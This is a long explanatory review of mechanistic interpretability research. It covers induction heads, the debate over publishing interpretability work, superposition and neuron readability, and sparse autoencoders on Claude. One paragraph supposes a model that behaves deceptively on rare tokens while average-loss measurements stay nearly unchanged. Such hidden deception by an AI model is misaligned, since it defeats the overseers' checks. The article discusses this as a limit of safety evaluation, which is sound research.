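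Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the loss used to train a model with a billion parameters. They left out every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair, so the model wasn't trained to predict those tokens. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than that of an ordinary model. Of the ordinary model's 128 heads, 12 had at some point in training put more than 80 per cent of their attention on the token that induction would copy, compared with only one head in the altered model.

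The altered model never went through the sudden change, but it still learned from examples. The researchers used 34 tasks whose answers a model can't find by copying a pattern, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The altered model got 19.5 per cent right and the ordinary one 20.6. When the researchers excluded prompts that happened to contain the right answer in another example, the altered model got 22.1 per cent right and the ordinary one 15.1, which suggests that the ordinary model had been getting some answers by copying. The two models also began to learn from examples at about the same time.

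Excluding so much text might have changed the model in other ways, so Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, against 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for the one that couldn't benefit from copying, so the drop in accuracy came from the choice of tokens rather than the number left out.

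This experiment is the best evidence against the stepping-stone idea, because it altered training instead of damaging a finished model. It isn't conclusive, since the altered model could still copy to some extent, both models did badly on many of the tasks, and the main results come from one training run of each. But a stricter version, which reduced copying by 89 per cent, still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two clearly differed.

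Strengthening induction heads doesn't reliably help either. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed training text with snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. Their models, which had up to a billion parameters, developed more induction activity but did not consistently get better at few-shot tasks. Disabling the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer still reduced performance more than disabling random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz also cite an earlier study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a few induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to 32 per cent on abstract pattern tasks. Results like these may partly reflect heads that do both jobs, like those Yin and Steinhardt found.

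*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined. In the smallest, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. A description of attention heads alone therefore leaves out something the model needs for copying. The larger drop doesn't show that the MLP layer is more important for its size, because an MLP layer is much bigger than a head.

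*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a component that copies directly from earlier text. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better. Induction heads therefore seem to be how transformers usually copy, and fewer form when another component does the copying.

The mechanism Elhage and colleagues described has held up well, and so has the finding that induction heads form suddenly and cause a visible change in the loss. In small models without MLP layers, there is still strong evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues measured it. The broader hypothesis has not held up for few-shot learning in models with a billion parameters or more. Neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Şahin and colleagues tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so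 their results are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models.

### Did publishing the work help people build stronger AI?

Engineers who design language models need a quick way to tell whether a new architecture can do what a transformer does. Induction provided one, because a small model can learn it and a failure is easy to see. The designers of H3, an architecture from December 2022, tested it on induction tasks, and the designers of Mamba, a similar later architecture, did the same.

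H3 and Hyena, which built on H3, are alternatives to attention for handling long texts. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples it. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, reports that H3's computation grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 would then multiply it by only about 2.2. According to the post, the designers of both H3 and Hyena credited Anthropic's induction-heads paper as an inspiration.

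The post's author had previously thought of the danger as mostly theoretical. But H3's speed came from the mathematics of another kind of model, and interpretability contributed an idea of what that model was missing and a way to test for it. One commenter said that designers had credited interpretability before, and that none of those ideas had lasted in the best models, as far as the commenter knew. That judgment may have been premature, since AI21 Labs has since released Jamba, a language model that combines attention with Mamba layers. It's hard to say, though, how much of Mamba's success is due to the test.

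By then AI safety researchers were arguing about whether to publish such work. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether it might improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety. They thought the answer depended on the particular piece of work.

The main argument for publishing was that very few people worked on interpretability and a great many worked on making models more capable, so a published result could speed up interpretability a lot while barely affecting capabilities. One commenter, who had students at the University of Melbourne, added that academics will publish something anyway, and that interpretability research would be better than work aimed only at capabilities.

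Another commenter quoted 1a3orn, a forum user who argued that interpretability needs software as well as theory, and that software gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. In 1a3orn's view, people who favour secrecy often imagine interpretability as a theory that one clever insight will complete. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone who trained a model could easily look inside it and did so.

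On the other side, a commenter argued that interpretability had been harmless only because it wasn't yet any good. If researchers understood the Go-playing program AlphaGo well enough to rewrite it by hand, they would also know a lot about how to build something stronger. The commenter thought safety and capabilities were "all one tech tree", like nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs, so researchers could not learn much about safety without also advancing capabilities. Another commenter, James Payor, said that people tend to use better understanding right away to build bigger and more complicated networks, and so end up understanding no more than before. He wanted researchers to share their findings within a smaller group.

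Nate Soares took a similar position in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported the research but wanted people to share results that could significantly advance the most capable models only with others who had promised not to use them that way. He acknowledged that secrecy would slow the research down.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, because they were mostly talking about different results. Those who wanted to publish mostly meant the results of 2023, which did little for capabilities, while those who wanted secrecy mostly meant the much better results the field hoped to get. The argument for openness is convincing for a paper like the one on induction heads, which other researchers could check and correct because it was public. The argument gets weaker as the methods improve, and nobody proposed a clear point at which to stop publishing.

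In the discussion of H3, one commenter replied that interpretability had produced as few new safety methods as capability gains. The commenter blamed Anthropic's exploratory approach of looking for whatever is there, arguing that if capabilities are easier to improve than safety, most of what researchers find this way will be useful for capabilities. The commenter wanted them to study something directly relevant to safety instead, such as what a model values. Another commenter answered that a targeted project can solve only the problem it targets, while a broad one might reveal dangers nobody had thought to look for. Finding such dangers had been Olah's main reason for the research.

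Anthropic was an awkward case for both sides because it published more interpretability research than anyone else and also trained large models. Some commenters suspected that its interpretability team was under pressure to help with capabilities, while others thought the team chose its own direction. Neither group had inside evidence. A company like Anthropic can also use such findings without publishing them, so secrecy would not have kept the findings from everyone who builds powerful AI.

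## Why are single neurons hard to read, and is superposition the reason?

Researchers worked out how induction heads function without interpreting any neurons, because the algebra of attention let them work directly from tokens and weights. MLP layers don't allow this, so researchers have to find out what the neurons respond to. In language models, most neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

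The usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to read is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share them. If that is right, each feature belongs to a combination of neurons, so a single neuron is the wrong thing to study. Anthropic argued for superposition in two papers in 2022. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the original evidence, and that most neurons in modern models have one main function.

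### Several jobs, or one unfamiliar job?

There was good reason to expect the neurons in an MLP layer to be readable. The layer applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so a feature with its own neuron can switch on and off without disturbing other features. This encourages features to line up with neurons during training, whereas nothing in the residual stream favours one direction over another. Features had often lined up with neurons in image models, but *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's team made "very little progress" on the first MLP layer of language models despite a lot of effort.

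Superposition is only one possible reason that a neuron is hard to read. The neuron might respond to a single thing that people don't recognise. One commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy in a model. The direction is more active when a system is warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. A neuron might also respond to different views of one thing, like an image neuron that fires for both the sign outside a grocery store and the shelves inside.

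Elhage and colleagues admitted they couldn't completely rule out some deep similarity between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had grouped unrelated things together. Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake.

### An activation function that makes neurons compete

In June 2022 Anthropic tried to solve the problem by changing the model. In a standard transformer, each neuron's output depends only on that neuron's own input. The new activation function, called a softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

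SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. Softmax turns the list into positive fractions that add up to 1, and the largest inputs get the largest fractions.

In a layer of four neurons, a feature with its own neuron might produce the inputs (2, 0, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into about (1.4, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same overall strength that uses all four neurons equally would produce (1, 1, 1, 1), which becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The first feature keeps 71 per cent of its strength and the second keeps 25 per cent, so SoLU pushes training towards giving each feature its own neuron.

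The team trained ordinary and SoLU models at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Some researchers then judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 snippets of text that made it fire strongly and had a minute or two to decide whether one rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that seemed readable from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent.

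In the 64-layer model the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the gain was smaller, but suggested that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

SoLU let the team interpret neurons in layers where it had previously failed. Three neurons in early layers responded to the word "die", one only in German, one only in Dutch and one only in Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron fired for numbers only when they referred to a count of people. The researchers could check their interpretations in a one-layer model, where a neuron's weights directly show which tokens it makes more likely. One neuron in that model fired on base64, a way of encoding data as jumbled letters and digits, and its weights raised the probability that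 more jumbled letters would follow.

But SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team fixed this by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, straight after SoLU. The models then performed like ordinary ones within about 5 per cent of their size. However, the rescaling also reverses much of SoLU's effect. If a feature uses many neurons, SoLU shrinks its activations and layer normalisation enlarges them again.

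Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that many features were still spread over many neurons as small activations, which somebody reading only the strong firings would miss. One researcher checked this by sorting about a thousand pieces of text that made one neuron fire. The neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after layer normalisation its weak firings were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. The difference was striking, though the check was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which.

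Model performance fell when the SoLU activation function discouraged features from sharing neurons, and recovered when layer normalisation let them share again. The team considered this the first real evidence for superposition, though only circumstantial. Performance could also have recovered because layer normalisation makes networks easier to train, which was why the team had originally tried it.

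They later lost confidence in the 60 per cent figure as well. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fired strongly would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this look less likely, especially in models designed so that strong firings would have a clear meaning.

### Two features in one dimension

Nobody could prove that a real language model used superposition, because nobody had a list of its true features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves.

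Each input to their toy network is a list x of n feature values. A value is usually zero, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, Σ I_i (x_i − x_i′)², where the importance I_i stands for how much feature i would improve a real network's predictions.

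The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network could store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), so that h is x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, then h is 0.6, and the network correctly reconstructs the first feature as 0.6 and the second as ReLU(−0.6) = 0.

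Errors arise only when both features are active. With values of 0.6 and 0.2, h is 0.4, so the network reconstructs 0.4 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.2. The error in each feature is always the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors together average 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the total squared error from sharing averages p²/3.

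The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the second feature's mean, p/2. The loss is then the second feature's variance, which is its average square, p/3, minus its squared mean, p²/4, or p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss than storing only one feature whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with only one feature stored, about nine times as much. Rarer features are active at the same time less often, so the relative advantage of sharing is larger.

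All this depends on ReLU. Without it, the network in the example would reconstruct the inactive second feature as −0.6 instead of 0. The loss from sharing would then be 2p/3, which for every value of p is worse than the loss from storing only one feature.

Whether sharing is better also depends on the features' relative importance. If either feature is ten times as important as the other, the same arithmetic favours sharing only when p is below 0.16. Above that, the network does better to ignore the less important one.

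Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The results formed a map with three regions, where networks either did not represent the extra feature, gave it the whole dimension, or represented it in the same dimension as another feature. They called the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The boundaries were sharp, as the calculation predicts, so a small change in how often the features occur can switch a network from one solution to another.

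### Pentagons, attacks and three ways out

Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions in which to store five features. When all five were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to the reconstruction of each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 would remove this false signal but also weaken true signals by the same amount. Opposite directions are useful because the two features on the far side get −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero without weakening true signals.

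In networks with hundreds of features, groups of them formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. A pair fits two features into one dimension, a triangle fits three into two, and a pentagon fits five into two. Arranging the features resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to work out how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a quirk of the toy network.

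They also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of features that shared neurons. This led them to suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

Superposition could also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.05. If the features don't overlap, the attacker can shift the network's measurement of a target feature by only 0.05. If 20 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, changing them all adds another 0.1, for a total shift of 0.15, three times as large. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks rose more than threefold as superposition developed. Elhage and colleagues called the evidence preliminary, and adversarial examples may have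 other causes in real networks.

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could build models without it, as Anthropic had tried with SoLU. They could leave the model alone and search afterwards for the combinations of neurons that represent features, which sparse autoencoders were later designed to do. Or they could combine the two approaches by changing the model just enough to make the search easier. The paper's phase diagram is discouraging for the first approach, because it shows that a network forced to give every feature its own dimension has to drop features it would otherwise have kept.

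### From toy networks to scaling laws

Elhage and colleagues had shown that superposition can happen, but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore took up the question in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which connects the toy networks to scaling laws.

They used a version of Anthropic's toy network in which they could control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the error fell in the smooth curve of a scaling law only if the features' frequencies followed a similar curve, with a few very common features and a long tail of rare ones. With a lot of superposition, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for a broad range of frequency distributions.

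If you pick two directions at random in a space of m dimensions, the square of their overlap averages 1/m, so if most of a model's error comes from overlaps, doubling the number of dimensions halves the error. Liu, Liu and Gore found that openly available language models were crowded in this way and that their loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to their width.

If this is right, superposition helps explain the scaling laws that Anthropic's founders had found at OpenAI without knowing their cause. But there are other explanations, and a match between two curves doesn't rule them out. The result is also about the vectors that represent tokens, which have to overlap because a model has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. That doesn't tell us whether an MLP neuron represents one feature or several, since a model could have overlapping vectors in its residual stream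 and still have readable neurons.

Superposition also makes it harder to study how features connect. If two features share neurons, any weight that acts on one also acts a little on the other, which creates apparent connections that do nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and regard them as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to how it produced one particular answer.

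### The case that researchers misread the evidence

At the start of 2026, most researchers still accepted that single neurons were hard to read. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) described widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental challenge to interpreting a language model's neurons.

Cammarata had believed this too. He worked with Olah at OpenAI, where they found the first examples, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. His essay starts with those examples, and he calls it informal and a working hypothesis.

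One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. In another case, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, and the researchers had concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata later re-examined this circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he and Olah had published and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no convincing second case.

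The last layer of InceptionV1 also had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and the network's design, which made its deep layers learn badly. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

He also tested superposition more directly by training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most confusing neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Elhage and colleagues had noticed something similar in SoLU models, where a small model's neuron for hexadecimal numbers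 seemed to split into neurons for particular characters in larger models.

This is good evidence about image classifiers, but it doesn't contradict the toy network results. In the calculations above, the features occur independently, so the network has no related features to merge. Real features are often related, and a network short of neurons may do better to stop distinguishing two kinds of car than to have one neuron respond to both cars and cats. The toy networks show that superposition is a good solution for rare, unrelated features, but they don't show how often a real network has to use it.

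Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Many neurons in modern models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

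Earlier results were very different. In 2023 Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the trained neuron would think it detected unrelated things, but its training history shows how they are connected. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

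The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. If responding to the Titanic and to steam engines is one job, a clever enough reader could probably connect many other pairs. Counting poles is also generous, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles rather than one neuron with two jobs. Cammarata is also mostly describing strong firings, the same restriction that made Anthropic distrust its own SoLU results.

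### Do the weak firings matter?

Three weeks after the essay became news, Goodfire published a technical companion that tested some of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model. Such a model divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They turned off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This is evidence against the suspicion that important features are hidden in weak activations, because removing nearly all of them should then have raised the loss far more. Still, the increase is about what you would expect from making the model a third smaller under the 2020 scaling law, in which doubling a model's parameters lowers its loss by about 5 per cent. The comparison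 is rough because the law describes older and simpler models.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because even a vague description such as "ships" would distinguish most passages about the Titanic from random ones. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong firings with firings simulated from the description alone, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. A model also used other descriptions to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

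Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. But the team concedes that some really are polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second role for "Tornado".

All the figures on sparsity came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In all four families of ordinary models, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In another family, Granite, the number rose from 121,000 to 170,000.

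inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2 per cent figure leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. Once that is included, Goodfire's model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together.

These results are compatible with Cammarata's main claim, because a neuron can be both necessary and readable. But they suggest that explaining a model's output takes more work as models grow. Explaining a single token from the largest Gemma model would mean considering 286,000 neurons, even if every one had a perfect label.

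### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

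In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, though it could still do different jobs at different times. Facts usually depended on many neurons, so researchers had to change a lot of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented something related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that selected neurons were usually better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, though usually not as good as classifiers trained for the purpose.

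Some evidence in favor of neurons came before Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, which take an extra step to find.

### What would settle it?

Cammarata's essay excited readers, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. It also drew interest from OpenAI, which held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

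Other researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives three replies. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda, who had worked on SoLU, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

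Potts's first complaint was fair in October but is less so now that Goodfire has published its experiments. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things, so they can both be right, just as you might know what 90 per cent of the words in a foreign contract mean and still have no idea what it commits you to. Elhage and colleagues made the same point in 2022, writing that even if every neuron were readable, people would still need a way to summarise millions of them. Cammarata accepts part of this. He said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

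People outside Goodfire could test the 90 per cent figure by labelling a random sample of neurons, including their weak firings. Others could then use the labels to predict how the neurons respond to inputs that almost match the labels. Given the label "the Titanic", they should be able to predict whether the neuron fires for the Lusitania. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study. If the labels worked only on strong firings or easy comparisons, the figure would mean much less than it seems to.

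That still wouldn't rule out superposition, which predicts more specifically that some later neuron reads a feature from a combination of earlier neurons whose own functions are unrelated to it. Cammarata says that the famous car example fails this test. Researchers could now use AI agents to search whole models for examples that pass. If they found many that changed the model's behaviour when disabled, superposition would again be a major part of the explanation. If a thorough search found almost none, it would be hard to keep treating superposition as the main reason neurons are difficult to read.

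Researchers could also check how much behaviour the readable neurons explain. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for small groups of neurons that work together. For one common feature of language, six neurons plus four that are always on preserved most of the model's prediction when the researchers removed the other neurons in the same MLP layers. But for many prompts, the search found no such group. The computation in those cases may involve many neurons, or the search may have missed the right group.

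The result also depends on the inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but recalled that interpretability was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. Average loss is a poor guide to that. If a model behaved deceptively on one token in a million, and removing the weak firings raised the loss on that token by 10 nats, the average would rise by only 0.00001 nats. An experiment could therefore remove nearly everything that mattered for safety and still produce a figure as small as 2.9 per cent.

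## Did the methods scale from toy models to commercial ones?

By late 2022 Anthropic had shown that toy networks could store several features in the same neurons, and it set out to separate the features in real networks. Within two years its researchers had found interpretable features in both a model with 512 neurons and one the company was selling. They never found all the features, though, and when they later tried to trace how a commercial model reached particular answers, they were satisfied with the result about a quarter of the time.

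### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network trained on a language model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the original vector:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

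x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here x is the activation vector and f_i is the strength of feature i. For each feature, the encoder has a list of weights w_i and a bias b_i, and the decoder has a direction d_i, which is a vector of length 1. The decoder also has a constant vector c. The ReLU allows a feature's strength to be exactly zero, so the feature can be absent.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

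loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation vector (0.6, 0.8) exactly from 0.6 of A and 0.8 of B, or from C alone at strength 1. The strengths add up to 1.4 with A and B but only 1 with C, so the penalty is smaller for C. This penalty lets the autoencoder find more features than there are neurons, provided that only a few are present at once.

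The penalty also makes training settle on a strength that is slightly too low. If λ is 0.1, using C at full strength gives no error and a penalty of 0.1. Using it at 0.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a lower total of 0.0975. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Anthropic's team believed it significantly harmed its autoencoders.

Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder learns. Afterwards, people or another language model read the texts that activate a feature and try to label it.

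### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. By then Anthropic had given up on building models in which each neuron responds to only one concept. Its researchers had even trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several concepts.

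A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that token right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favors a neuron that fires for two features.

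So the team left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied the autoencoder with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so somebody studying neurons one by one would have missed the feature. Training an autoencoder on a second model, which started from different random weights, produced nearly the same feature.

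To check more typical features, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn couldn't even guess what the median neuron represented. Jermyn looked at weak firings as well as strong ones, a precaution Anthropic had not taken in its SoLU ratings. The sample was small and the only rater was on the team, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it, and automated scoring by Claude also favoured the features.

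Patterns in the text might have produced readable features whatever the model was doing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. So training had given the model structure that the text alone doesn't explain.

With a dictionary of 512 features, the autoencoder found one for base64-encoded data; with 4,096, it found three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for that distinction, which favours a method that doesn't require researchers to specify features in advance. But this "feature splitting" also means that the features found depend partly on the dictionary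 size the researchers chose.

### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model can barely write a sentence, and many people doubted that the method would work on a much more capable one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some of Anthropic's founders had earlier worked out scaling laws for language models, and the team did the same for autoencoders to decide how to divide computation between more features and longer training.

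One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered in this way, Golden Gate Claude, which Willison (2025) called "delightful" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

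Changing a feature's strength, as in this demonstration, is a way to test whether the model uses it or whether it only tracks something in the text. A feature for errors in code was more informative. It responded to a misspelled variable in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a misspelling in English prose. When the team turned it up on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another feature, for functions that add numbers, could make Claude claim that a multiplication function returned 3 when given 1 and 2.

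These examples were hand-picked, but in random samples features were again considerably easier to interpret than neurons. For 82 per cent of the features tested in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### The missing features

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. About 65 per cent of the features in that dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that did.

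Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up. A concept had an even chance of having one if its frequency was slightly below one over the number of working features, or about once in 12 million tokens. To get a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens, researchers would need about a billion working features, some 83 times as many. The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features times the amount of data, and Templeton and colleagues expected the data needed to grow in step with the features. On those assumptions, the larger autoencoder would take nearly 7,000 times as much computation and still cover only one layer.

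The team concluded that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude took, and that the field needed far more efficient methods. A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of others, as when features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But missing rare concepts is a problem if the purpose is to find faults nobody has seen before.

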